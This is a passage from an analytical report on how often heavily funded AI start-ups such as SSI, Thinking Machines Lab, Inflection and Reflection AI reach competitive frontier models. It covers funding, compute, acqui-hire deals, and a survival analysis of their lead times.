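With 28 months of silence and two and a half months left in the year, the rule gives a 92% chance of continued silence (29 ÷ 31.5) and an 8% chance of a release. In mid-August, with 26 months of silence and four and a half months left, it would have given about a 14% chance of a release. FutureSearch therefore seems to have added about 24 points for the rumour and the other news, then removed them all when the rumour failed. That is a reasonable reaction to Baker's claim, but it is less clearly right for the Nvidia deal, which still stands.

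FutureSearch acknowledges this. It thinks a release in 2027 is more likely than one in 2026, because a lab that has just bought ten times as much compute is usually at the start of a training run. It also cites Sutskever's interview with Patel, in which Sutskever said that even a lab going straight for superintelligence would release it gradually. FutureSearch dates the interview to July 2026, but 机器之心 dates it to November 2025. If the earlier date is right, SSI had gone nine months without acting on the remark by August, which makes the remark weaker evidence that a release was near.

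The longer forecast covers SSI's first public work through the end of 2028. FutureSearch gives a 42% chance to no public work, 30% to a research publication or demonstration, 21% to a model that others can use over the internet, and 7% to a product for consumers or businesses. Based only on SSI's silence so far, Laplace's rule would put the chance of no public work at about 52%, so FutureSearch is slightly more optimistic. It considers a technical report more likely than a model because a report takes few resources to produce and would let a lab concerned with safety show progress without giving anyone access to the model.

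Even SSI's reported valuation may stop being informative. FutureSearch estimates about a 50% chance that the last reported valuation at the end of 2027 will be exactly $32 billion, the figure from April 2025. SSI has already taken several billion dollars from Nvidia without disclosing a new valuation, and it could do so again.

### Thinking Machines Lab before Inkling

In April 2025 outsiders knew roughly as little about Thinking Machines Lab's work as about SSI's. The start-up had hired several well-known researchers from OpenAI, including John Schulman and Barret Zoph, and was seeking $2 billion. It raised the money that July from investors including Nvidia, the chipmaker AMD and the trading firm Jane Street, according to The Tribune. The lab had no product at the time, and Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* called the deal a record seed round.

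Thinking Machines Lab then published research posts on a blog called *Connectionism* and launched Tinker, a service for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular task. *Murati's Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates uses Tinker to improve AI models' performance on financial work. Having a paying customer is evidence that the lab could run training software reliably for other people, but not that it could pre-train a large model of its own, which is a much bigger job.

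That evidence came in May 2026, when Thinking Machines Lab previewed an "interaction model" designed to handle speech, video and text continuously, so that people can interrupt it or fall silent as they would with another person. AllMind's *Mira Murati’s Startup Unveils Interaction Models for Real-Time Human-AI Collaboration* reports that it has 276 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are used for each token. Inkling Small, which the lab released in July, has the same two parameter counts, so the models may share a base. If so, outsiders had about two months' notice of a model whose general abilities they could not yet test.

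Financial news from the same period was contradictory. After the 2025 round, the lab was reportedly discussing a larger one, but no such round had closed by the time Inkling came out, and several employees had left for Meta and OpenAI. In September 2026, The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported new talks to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of $40 billion or more. Dina's *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (2026) soon relayed a figure of $5–6 billion, with Nvidia supplying about half. By 9 November, the round was due to close that month at $5 billion, led by the investment firm Accel, but iXBT's *Инвесторы удвоили ставку на Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) noted that neither the lab nor Accel would comment.

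Meanwhile, a third of Thinking Machines Lab's team had left, according to *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (Стаценко, 2026). The models the lab had released were a better guide to its prospects than the departures, which suggested decline, or its valuation, which suggested success.

### Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling on 15 July 2026, 17 months after the company's launch. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active for each token, which the lab trained from scratch on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. The usual rule of thumb gives its pre-training compute:

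6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is about half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which was more than three years old by then, and less than a twentieth of the estimate for Grok 3. On H100s at a third of peak speed, it would take about 4.6 million GPU-hours, or $9 million at $2 an hour, which is less than half a per cent of the seed round. This figure excludes salaries, failed experiments and the later stages of training, but the lab could clearly have paid for a much larger run. As with Anthropic's early papers, the published model showed only the minimum the lab could do, and Axios reported that the lab was already training more powerful successors.

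The lab wrote that Inkling "is not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed" and presented it as a good base for customers to fine-tune. In the final phase of training, it used data from other open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. This is a form of distillation, but because the lab disclosed it, there was no dispute like the one over DeepSeek.

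Outsiders could check the claims immediately. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026) reports that Inkling scored 41 on the benchmarking company's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. The previous best American open model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, had scored 38. Inkling also beat Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek's V4 Flash on a test of realistic office work, but The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling* reports that the best Chinese open models were ahead overall.

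Inkling did badly on a test of factual questions. It answered 40% correctly and about 38% incorrectly, so its overall score, correct answers minus wrong ones, was only +2. Its "hallucination rate" was 63%, meaning that when it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 63% of the time instead of admitting that it didn't know.

Individuals also learned some things about the model. In *Inkling*, Willison (2026) asked it to draw a pelican riding a bicycle and then describe the picture, and it described the bird as a stork or a seagull. He also found that the lab had documented almost nothing about its training data, so the open weights had not made the data any more visible. The researcher Sebastian Raschka read the model's design and found small convolutions, operations that mix information between neighbouring tokens, in every layer. He noted that the lab had not published a test of the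 model without them, so nobody outside could say how much they helped.

An outsider can easily misread even good evidence about the later models, because Artificial Analysis revised its index after July and scores on the new version are much lower.

| Model | Released | Parameters, in billions (active) | July index | Later index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | July 2026 | 975 (41) | 41 | – |
| Inkling Small | July 2026 | 276 (12) | 40 | 10 |
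| Inkling 2 Small | November 2026 | 594 (17) | – | 31 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | November 2026 | 26.4 (3.4) | – | 20 |

On Artificial Analysis' revised index, the lab's small model went from 10 points (Inkling Small) to 31 (Inkling 2 Small) in a little over three months. Inkling's 41 can't be compared directly with Inkling 2 Small's 31 because it comes from the index before the revision. On that earlier version, Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026) gave Inkling Small 40 points.

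The lab attributed the gain to more efficient pre-training and a large run of reinforcement learning (training with rewards for good results) on hundreds of thousands of long programming tasks. It had tried early versions on OpenCode, a programming tool, under the name Fledge-Alpha. Someone who came across Fledge-Alpha might have noticed a capable new model without knowing whose it was. Inkling 2 Small was at first available only through Tinker, and the lab planned to publish the weights a week later, after outside safety testing. Inkling 2 Mini is small enough to run on a Mac with 32 gigabytes of memory, and it passes each token three times through the same 12 middle layers to get more out of fewer weights, according to kv.by's *Компания Thinking Machines Lab выпустила ИИ-модель Inkling 2 Mini*.

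### Two labs with the same early signals

In the summer of 2025 the public signals, if anything, favoured SSI. It had raised more money than Thinking Machines Lab, at almost three times the valuation, and its founder was the more famous researcher. Later both had Nvidia as an investor and access to its newest hardware. Both also had ties to Google's cloud business, and Thinking Machines Lab reportedly signed a deal with it worth billions of dollars. Outsiders could not tell from any of this which of the two would have a model to show by the end of 2026.

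SSI may be ahead anyway. FutureSearch calls it the most credible challenger to the leading labs among the neolabs, though it rates SSI's observable output the lowest. FutureSearch bases that judgement on Sutskever's record and on the compute it expects SSI to have, a median estimate of 0.29 gigawatts in 2028, about twice what xAI requested for its first Memphis site. Someone who gives more weight to finished work would rank Thinking Machines Lab higher, and I don't think the public evidence can settle which lab is ahead.

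## How many heavily funded entrants failed to stay at the frontier?

SSI and Thinking Machines Lab are too young to judge, but some older entrants have stopped trying to match the best models. Inflection AI is the best-documented case. By mid-2023 it had raised more than Anthropic had before releasing Claude, and it was planning a bigger cluster than xAI was renting a year later. Nine months after its largest funding round, nearly all its staff had left for Microsoft.

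### Inflection AI's rise

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection in March 2022 with the researcher Karén Simonyan and the investor Reid Hoffman. They described it as an "AI-first consumer products company", according to *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers in the UK. In May 2023 Inflection released Pi, a free chatbot that it promoted as a friendly, emotionally intelligent companion and coach.

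In June 2023 Inflection AI announced a $1.3 billion round from Microsoft, Hoffman, Bill Gates, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Nvidia, which brought its total funding to $1.525 billion. It was also working with Nvidia and CoreWeave to build what it called the largest AI cluster in the world, with 22,000 H100s. VentureBeat reported a valuation of $4 billion and compared the planned cluster with Meta's 16,000 GPUs. Silicon UK's *Microsoft-Backed Chatbot Maker Inflection AI Raises $1.3bn* reported that part of the round came as cloud computing credit rather than cash, but nobody published the split.

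An H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the usual choice for training in 2023, is about 10¹⁵ operations a second, half its 8-bit speed. At a third of that peak, 22,000 H100s could perform about 5.7 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, nearly three times Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute. An outsider in 2023 could reasonably have expected a model trained with much more compute than GPT-4 within a year or so.

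Inflection AI claimed in *Inflection-2.5*, published on 7 March 2024, that Inflection-2 had been the second-best language model in the world when it came out the previous November, and that the new model approached GPT-4's performance with 40% of the training compute. The Decoder gave the claimed score as 94% of GPT-4's average. Inflection ran the tests itself, and GPT-4 was a year old. One competitor told the CMA that Inflection's figures put it close to the leading chatbots, but that the company had released only a limited set of results.

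The compute claim suggests that Inflection made little use of its planned cluster for this model. With Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4,

0.4 × 2 × 10²⁵ = 8 × 10²⁴ operations,

which the full 22,000 chips could perform in about 13 days at the same speed. Perhaps most of the chips had not arrived, or Inflection was using them for experiments and for running Pi. In either case, the number that attracted attention in June 2023 described a machine whose power never showed up in a released model.

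### The Microsoft deal

On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman to run its consumer AI business, with Simonyan as chief scientist. Almost all of Inflection's team went too. The CMA lists what Microsoft got besides the people:

- a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property
- a waiver, in which Inflection and its shareholders gave up any legal claims over the hiring
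- access to computing clusters.

Microsoft also increased its existing line of credit to Inflection and lent back some of the hired staff for a transition period. The CMA redacted the sums. The Information reported at the time that Microsoft was paying about $650 million, most of it for the licence.

On the day of the deal, Fortune (2024) asked what it was if not an acquisition, and noted that American regulators were already examining Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. In September, the CMA decided that the deal was a merger under UK law, because the team and its know-how are the core of any business that develops such models. It cleared the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter.

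According to the CMA's footnotes, Microsoft and Inflection had a letter of intent dated 1 March 2024. Inflection published its 2.5 model on 7 March, and Microsoft's board papers are dated 12 March. Inflection's most impressive public result therefore came out while its leaders were already arranging to leave. An analyst could reasonably have raised their estimate of Inflection's chances on 7 March, but would have been wrong within two weeks.

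Inflection still exists. It appointed a new chief executive, turned to selling AI to businesses, and in August 2024 limited how many messages free users could send to Pi.

### What differed from xAI?

In the spring of 2024, Inflection and xAI had similar public signals, and Inflection's were better in some respects. Inflection had announced 22,000 H100s, while xAI was reportedly renting about 16,000 from Oracle. Their first models had tied on one test and nearly tied on another.

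Pi was unpopular, but this doesn't separate the two companies either. The CMA used Microsoft's web traffic data to rank 14 chatbots by UK visits in February 2024. Pi came tenth, well behind the ninth, with less than 5% of visits. Its visits barely grew in early 2024, while many competitors grew a lot. But xAI's Grok and Mistral's Le Chat also had less than 5%, and the order of the CMA's table suggests that both had fewer visits than Pi. Web visits undercount Grok, which people mostly used through X, but low traffic did not stop xAI or Mistral.

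Money explains more of the difference between Inflection and xAI. In May 2024, two months after Inflection's leaders left, xAI announced its $6 billion round, which could pay for 100,000 H100s. Inflection would have needed a similar sum to keep up. Pi was free, and Microsoft told the CMA it believed that Inflection had not yet earned anything from its products and that subscriptions were unlikely to cover the cost of developing models. xAI wasn't funding its training from revenue either, but Musk could raise billions on his reputation, and his other companies could support it.

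The two companies also had different owners. Musk had started xAI to compete with OpenAI and was not available for hire, whereas Suleyman was. Microsoft, one of Inflection's largest investors, wanted to hire him and was also lending Inflection money. The CMA withheld much of the evidence about Inflection's difficulties and its founders' motives, so weighing these reasons is partly guesswork. According to one submission it did publish, the deal let the team keep working on consumer AI "with the necessary financial resources available within Microsoft".

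An outsider could have known that Inflection's Pi was free and that Microsoft was both an investor and a lender, but not that Inflection and Microsoft were negotiating. Rivals had lost interest in Inflection before the negotiations. Between late 2022 and mid-2023, internal documents from a company whose name the CMA removed, probably OpenAI, occasionally mentioned Inflection as a potential competitor in AGI. Later documents tended to stress the differences between the two companies. When the CMA asked other AI developers about Inflection in 2024, several did not know it well enough to give a view.

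### Adept, Character.AI, Aleph Alpha and 01.AI

Four other companies followed a similar path with less money.

| Company | Money raised | Best-known model | Change of course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adept, San Francisco | About $415 million | Fuyu-Heavy, for text and images | Amazon hired its chief executive and much of the team in June 2024 and licensed its technology |
| Character.AI, California | About $190 million | Private models behind its role-playing chatbots | Google hired its founders in August 2024 and licensed its technology |
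| Aleph Alpha, Heidelberg | Over $500 million announced, much of it not equity | Luminous, up to 70 billion parameters | Turned in 2024 to software that helps companies and governments use AI models |
| 01.AI, Beijing | Hundreds of millions, by press reports | Yi-Lightning, near the top of Chatbot Arena in October 2024 | Stopped training its largest models by early 2025 and built products on DeepSeek's |

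Adept and Character.AI ended in deals structured like Inflection's, and all three deals came within five months. Character.AI had 5–10% of UK chatbot visits in February 2024, more than Anthropic's Claude, according to CMA data, so a lack of users doesn't explain its failure. Aleph Alpha and 01.AI kept their companies but stopped competing on general models. 01.AI was close to the frontier with Yi-Lightning only a few months before it changed course, so having a good model didn't keep it at the frontier, as had also been true of Inflection.

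Large companies are still making such deals. In November 2026 Newcomer's *VC Funding Keeps Flowing* named the start-up Decart as the latest target of a "reverse acquihire" by Amazon.

### Reflection AI

Reflection AI may be next. Two DeepMind researchers, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, founded it in early 2024, and it worked privately for its first year on coding agents, programs that write software with little supervision. According to FutureSearch, it launched publicly in March 2025 with $130 million. In October 2025 it raised $2 billion at an $8 billion valuation, with Nvidia among the investors, and began presenting itself as an American answer to DeepSeek. FutureSearch also counts a round of about $2.5 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $25 billion before the new money. That round got little coverage, and in a separate analysis FutureSearch treats only $2.13 billion of the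 $4.63 billion total as firmly confirmed.

Reflection rents computing power at SpaceX's Colossus 2 site for roughly $150 million a month, on a lease that either side can end with 90 days' notice. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would pay for about 100,000 H100s running continuously, as many as xAI had when it switched on the first Colossus. The site's newer chips cost more to rent, so Reflection probably has fewer chips than that. At this rate, the confirmed funding would cover 14 months of rent and the reported total 31 months, not counting salaries or a further $1 billion computing deal with the cloud company Nebius.

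Reflection's first open-weight model, Beam 1.0, came out on 16 October 2026 with 501 billion parameters. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* counted more than 40 launch partners, including Amazon's cloud division and Microsoft. Beam scored 30 on Artificial Analysis' revised index, which put it tenth among open-weight models. The best open model scored 46, and fifth place among all models required 54. Beam was not near the frontier, though it was ahead of Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling, which would have scored about 25 on the revised index.

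In August, FutureSearch's median forecast for the model's release was around 25 January 2027. That was about three months too late, and the actual release fell at the early edge of its 80% range. Reflection had been promising the model for "later this year" since February, and The Information had reported a plan for a first model in 2026 and a larger one in early 2027. The SpaceX chips had become available only in June, and FutureSearch thought nobody could fit a frontier training run and the later stages of training into a quarter. Reflection took about four months. It may have started on other chips, or Beam may have been a smaller run than FutureSearch had in mind.

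Days before the weights came out, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was in early talks to buy Reflection or invest more in it. *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake* (Constantin, 2026) reported another option, an "acqui-hire" that could bring Nvidia the staff and technology without a lengthy review. An acqui-hire may not avoid such a review, at least in Britain, where the CMA has already ruled that hiring a team can count as a merger.

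The purchase does not seem to have closed. The newsletter thezvi listed "Nvidia to buy Reflection" among that week's topics, but this was probably shorthand for the talks. On 30 November, *NVIDIA reportedly in talks for a bigger Reflection AI deal* (Mark, 2026) still described the talks as early-stage, though it may only have been repeating the October reports. Meanwhile, Newcomer reported that investors feared Nvidia would stop backing open-model start-ups without its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who then returned to the company.

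### What the neolab totals hide

The Economist counted 29 neolabs with $23 billion in funding, according to Singh, or about $800 million each on average. But SSI's $8 billion is 35% of the total. SSI, Reflection (a reported $4.6 billion), Thinking Machines Lab ($2 billion), Ineffable Intelligence and AMI Labs (about $1 billion each) together account for nearly three-quarters of the money, assuming The Economist included all five at these amounts. Most neolabs therefore have too little money to pay for a frontier training run, and counting them all as entrants would exaggerate the failure rate.

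Fewer than 35% of the 29 neolabs, or at most ten, had a commercial offering. Having one is also a loose measure of progress, because a company can sell a product before releasing a model, as Thinking Machines Lab did with Tinker.

FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* forecasts when six of these companies will have a frontier model. It counts a model as frontier if it ranks in the top five of a recognised index or, for a lab that releases nothing, if independent experts credibly judge it to be in that class.

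| Company | Best-known founder | Median forecast | Earliest likely date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | Ilya Sutskever | April 2031 | November 2027 |
| Reflection AI | Misha Laskin | October 2031 | June 2028 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Mira Murati | January 2032 | July 2028 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver, formerly of DeepMind | October 2036 | August 2029 |
| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean, formerly of Google | January 2038 | June 2029 |
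| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta | June 2039 | September 2030 |

The ranges are very wide, and four of the six end in "never". Silver and LeCun are also betting against the usual way of building language models, so they could succeed without ranking high on an index designed for such models. FutureSearch's definition would only partly capture that kind of success.

### The share that succeeded

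The success rate depends on which companies are on the list, how much money counts as heavy funding and how close to the frontier a model has to come. This list combines the eight older companies that raised outside money with FutureSearch's six. Each company's total covers money raised before its first near-frontier model or change of course, or up to November 2026 if neither has happened. The list excludes DeepSeek and the Technology Innovation Institute because neither depended on outside investors.

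| Entrant | Founded | Money raised | Model near the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 2023 | Over $6 billion | Yes |
| Anthropic | 2021 | $704 million, or $1.004 billion with Google's reported investment | Yes |
| Mistral | 2023 | About $0.5 billion | Yes, narrowly |
| Inflection AI | 2022 | $1.5 billion | Arguable |
| 01.AI | 2023 | Hundreds of millions | Arguable |
| Aleph Alpha | 2019 | Over $0.5 billion announced | No |
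| Adept | 2022 | $0.4 billion | No |
| Character.AI | 2021 | $0.2 billion | No |
| SSI | 2024 | About $8 billion | No model yet |
| Reflection AI | 2024 | $2.1–4.6 billion | No |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 2025 | $2 billion | No |
| Ineffable Intelligence | 2025 | $1.1 billion | No model yet |
| AMI Labs | 2025 | $1.03 billion | No model yet |
| Discovery Loop | 2026 | Hundreds of millions | No model yet |

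Inflection and 01.AI are arguable cases because the evidence for Inflection comes from its own tests, and the evidence for 01.AI is mainly a ranking based on users' votes. The next table counts them both ways.

| List | At least | Entrants | Clear successes | Including arguable ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | $100 million | 14 | 3 (21%) | 5 (36%) |
| All | $1 billion | 8 | 2 (25%) | 3 (38%) |
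| All | $2 billion | 4 | 1 (25%) | 1 (25%) |
| Founded before 2024 | $100 million | 8 | 3 (38%) | 5 (63%) |
| Founded before 2024 | $1 billion | 3 | 2 (67%) | 3 (100%) |
| Founded since 2024 | $100 million | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the funding threshold hardly changes the share of successes in the full list, so more money did not clearly improve these companies' chances. Company age matters much more. The full list counts the six neolabs as failures, although some may just need more time, and excluding them raises the success rate of billion-dollar entrants from 25% to 67%.

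With so few companies, the results also depend on which money counts as funding. Anthropic exceeds the $1 billion threshold by $4 million, and only if Google's reported $300 million counts. Without it, the clear successes at that threshold fall from two of eight to one of seven, or 14%. Counting a parent company's money would add DeepSeek, whose parent High-Flyer spent about $166 million on two clusters alone, and raise the first row to four of 15, or 27%.

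The list is also biased towards success, because it was compiled afterwards from companies that became well known. Lists made at the time are a useful check. The internal documents quoted by the CMA mostly mention Inflection alongside Adept, Anthropic, Character.ai, Midjourney and Stability. Midjourney and Stability are best known for generating images. Of the other four, which were building general language models, only Anthropic is near the frontier today. The start-ups on S&P Global's early 2024 list did slightly better, with five of 14 not stalled by its valuation measure.

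Staying near the frontier is harder than reaching it. Of the 14 entrants, only Anthropic and possibly xAI have stayed there (7–14%). Mistral is competitive mainly among open models. FutureSearch names xAI, along with Google and Meta, among the companies that "can't keep up" despite their far greater resources.

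## How long is it from the first public signal to a competitive model?

Two intervals are measured for each entrant, both starting from the first public report that it was setting out to train large general-purpose models, whether the report was about the lab, its computing power or its funding. For some companies only a founding date is firm, so that date is used instead. The first interval ends when outsiders can use or download a model the entrant trained itself, and the second ends when the entrant releases a competitive model. The count ends on 30 November 2026.

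A model counts as competitive if its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) was within seven points of the best model already out. Epoch AI calculates the index by combining the results of many benchmarks into one scale, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, and that models without reasoning rose 6 points a year. Seven points is therefore six months of progress at the newer pace and 14 months at the older one. The threshold is a judgement call, and a stricter one changes some of the dates below.

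Epoch AI gives a model an ECI score only if it has at least four benchmark results, and the first Claude has no score, so its measure here is Chatbot Arena's ranking by users' votes. LMSYS Org's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 4)* (2023) ranked Claude second, with a rating of 1195 to GPT-4's 1225. A 30-point gap means voters would prefer GPT-4 about 54% of the time. LMSYS, which ran the site, warned that ordinary users have trouble judging answers to difficult questions, so the true gap may have been larger. Claude 2, released four months after the first Claude, was 6.7 points behind GPT-4 on the ECI and only just qualifies as competitive.

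Inflection-2.5 and 01.AI's Yi-Lightning also have no ECI score and, as in the previous section, are arguable cases. The main estimate counts them as failures, and a variant counts them as successes.

### The lead times

| Entrant | Clock starts | First own model (months) | Competitive model (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleph Alpha | 2019, founding | – | None; changed course in 2024 |
| Character.AI | 2021, founding | – | None; founders left in August 2024 |
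| Anthropic | 28 May 2021, announcement | Claude, 14 March 2023 (21.5) | Claude (21.5) |
| Adept | 2022, founding | – | None; much of the team left in June 2024 |
| Inflection AI | March 2022, founding | Pi, May 2023 (14) | Arguable: Inflection-2.5, March 2024 (24) |
| TII | April 2022, Noor | Falcon-40B, 25 May 2023 (13) | None after 55 |
| xAI | 27 February 2023, press report | Grok-1, 3 November 2023 (8.2) | Grok-2, 12 December 2024 (21.5) |
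| DeepSeek | 11 April 2023, WeChat post | DeepSeek-Coder, 2 November 2023 (6.7) | V2, 7 May 2024 (12.9) |
| Mistral | 13 June 2023, seed round | Mistral 7B, 27 September 2023 (3.5) | Mistral Large, 26 February 2024 (8.5) |
| 01.AI | 2023, founding | Yi-34B, 2 November 2023 (at most 10) | Arguable: Yi-Lightning, October 2024 (12–21) |
| SSI | June 2024, founding | None after 29 | None after 29 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | February 2025, launch | Inkling, 15 July 2026 (17) | None after 21 |
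| Reflection AI | March 2025, launch | Beam 1.0, 16 October 2026 (19) | None after 20 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Late 2025, founding | None after about 12 | None after about 12 |
| AMI Labs | Late 2025, founding | None after about 12 | None after about 12 |
| Discovery Loop | August 2026, founding | None after 3 | None after 3 |

The dashes mark three companies whose first models never came near the frontier and whose release dates make no difference to the estimates below.

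xAI may have had a qualifying model before the date given here, because Epoch AI scored the December 2024 version of Grok-2, and that label suggests there was an earlier version. Anthropic's lead time is long partly because it delayed releasing Claude.

Most of the first models were far from competitive. The next table shows how far each was behind the best model available on the day of its release, calculated from Epoch AI's scores.

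| Entrant | First own model | Points behind | Later model | Points behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Mistral 7B | 14.4 | Mistral Large | 5.2 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-Coder, 33 billion parameters | 30.6 | V2 | 3.0 |
| TII | Falcon-40B | 22.3 | Falcon-180B | 14.5 |
| 01.AI | Yi-34B | 9.2 | Yi-Lightning | Not scored |
| xAI | Grok-1 | Not scored | Grok-2 | 5.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude | Not scored | Claude 2 | 6.7 |
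| Thinking Machines Lab | Inkling | 13.8 | Inkling Small | 12.3 |

DeepSeek-Coder's gap exaggerates DeepSeek's weakness because, as Epoch AI cautions, specialised models can get low scores despite being very good in their own field. Still, observers could easily have dismissed DeepSeek or Mistral based on these first results. DeepSeek released a competitive model six months after its first one, Mistral five months after, and xAI 13 months after. Someone who started watching each company only when its first model came out would still have had that long to prepare. They would have had no such time with Anthropic, because its first public model was already competitive.

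### How much the dates can move

DeepSeek's time to a competitive model depends heavily on the chosen start and end points. From the April 2023 announcement, it took 12.9 months to release V2 and 20.5 months to release V3. V3 came three to four years after High-Flyer completed its large cluster in 2021. But the cluster became a public signal only when High-Flyer described it, which it had done by 2022 at the latest, when its researchers spoke at an Nvidia conference. V3 came two to three years after that conference.

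The later start date is better for comparing companies. High-Flyer had the chips in 2021, but outsiders had little reason to think it would use them to train a general-purpose model. Anyone who measures DeepSeek's lead time from its chips should also measure Mistral's from its founders' earlier papers and TII's from its creation in 2020, which would make every lead time longer. A government that kept a list of large clusters would care about the earlier date, because it could have asked High-Flyer what its cluster was for.

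The choice of end date matters too. Under the seven-point rule, DeepSeek's V2 counts as competitive and V3 does not, although most people would choose V3 because it led directly to R1. V3 missed the cutoff because OpenAI had released o1 nine days earlier, on 17 December 2024, and V3 scored 9.6 points below it. If V3 had come out ten days earlier, it would have been 3.5 points behind the best model. In January 2025, R1 narrowed the gap to 3 points.

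Requiring a model to come within four points on the ECI would delay three of the four successes. Mistral would qualify with Mistral Large 2 at 13 months, xAI with Grok 3 at 24 months and Anthropic with Claude 3 Opus at 33 months. DeepSeek would still qualify with V2. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval is 113.6 to 124.0 for Mistral Large and 120.8 to 130.1 for GPT-4, so the true gap between them, estimated at 5.2 points, could be more than seven. Epoch AI also says that developers of open-weight models may optimise more for benchmarks, which would inflate V2's score in particular.

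### A survival estimate

The four successes had a median lead time of 17 months, but this is a poor forecast for a new entrant because it excludes labs that have not yet succeeded. SSI, for example, has worked for 29 months without a competitive model, so its lead time will be longer than 29 months if it ever produces one. The median is especially misleading soon after a wave of start-ups, when only the fastest of them could have succeeded.

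Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They use the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each patient for as long as the researchers observed them. Applied here, each time an entrant succeeds,

share still without a competitive model = previous share × (1 − successes ÷ entrants still being counted).

A young lab stays in the count only for as long as it has been observed. Discovery Loop, for example, has existed for only three months, so it provides no evidence about month eight. Companies that gave up stay in the count to the end, because they had almost no chance of later success. The standard method would remove them on the day they stopped, which assumes that they were as likely to succeed later as the companies that carried on.

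| Months | Who succeeded | Entrants still counted | Calculation | Share still without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | Mistral | 15 | 14 ÷ 15 | 93% |
| 12.9 | DeepSeek | 12 | 93% × 11 ÷ 12 | 86% |
| 21.5 | Anthropic and xAI | 9 | 86% × 7 ÷ 9 | 67% |

The count of developers still under observation without a competitive model starts at 15 because Discovery Loop has already left it. It falls to 12 after Mistral produces a competitive model and the observation periods for Ineffable Intelligence and AMI Labs end. DeepSeek then produces one too, and the observation periods for Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab end before month 21.5, leaving 9.

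An entrant on this list had about a one in three chance of releasing a competitive model within 22 months. There is no median time, because fewer than half are estimated to have succeeded and none succeeded after 22 months. The standard method would drop companies from the calculation once they quit, but that raises the figure only to 36%. If 01.AI started around the middle of 2023, it is the only company that stopped before month 21.5.

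The arguable cases affect the result far more. Counting both Yi-Lightning and Inflection-2.5 as competitive raises the share of successes at 24 months to 51%, giving a median lead time of about two years. Whether there is a typical lead time at all depends on how one classifies these two models, and the only evidence for one of them is its developer's own test results.

With only sixteen companies, the estimate is imprecise. Greenwood's formula, the usual way to calculate the error, gives a 95% range of roughly 6% to 61% for the chance of success within 22 months. That range doesn't account for companies missing from the list. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, is missing even though its Kimi K3 came within 5.2 points of the best model in July 2026, so including it would add a success. But the list also leaves out start-ups that folded before anyone wrote about them, which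 would add failures. Its bias towards well-known companies probably makes the estimate too high.

Lead times can be short. Mistral took eight and a half months to go from its first public signal to a competitive model, and a monitoring system that assumed at least two years' notice would have been wrong about all four successful developers.

### Are lead times getting longer?

The time from a developer's first public signal to its first own model fell and then rose. Anthropic, Inflection and TII, whose first public signals came in 2021 and 2022, took 13 to 21.5 months. The four entrants of 2023 took at most ten months. Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection took 17 and 19 months, and SSI has not released a model after 29 months.

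Rising costs may partly explain the recent increase, but the evidence that cost is the main obstacle is weak. At the 2.4-fold annual growth that Cottier and colleagues measured, a frontier training run in 2026 would cost about 14 times as much as one in 2023, and a new lab needs longer to raise that much and to get the chips. However, Thinking Machines Lab's compute for Inkling would have cost less than half a per cent of its seed round. According to Epoch AI, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly half of what Inkling took. Kimi K2.5 scored about the same and came out almost six months earlier. Moonshot apparently had better methods or more practice, which a lab cannot get quickly with money alone.

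The frontier is also advancing faster, so a newcomer that trails by a given number of months now trails by many more points. Inkling was 13.8 points behind the best model in July 2026, but the frontier had passed Inkling's score only 11 months earlier, when GPT-5 came out. By the same measure, DeepSeek's V2 was 14 months behind GPT-4. The comparison is rough, because GPT-4 was far ahead of almost everything else for most of a year.

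Established companies also struggle to release competitive models. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was 12.5 points behind the best model in April 2026, and Mistral Medium 3.5 was 19 points behind a few days later. Neither would count as competitive under the rule that DeepSeek's V2 and Mistral Large once passed. It isn't surprising that first-time developers fall short when companies with three years' experience do too.

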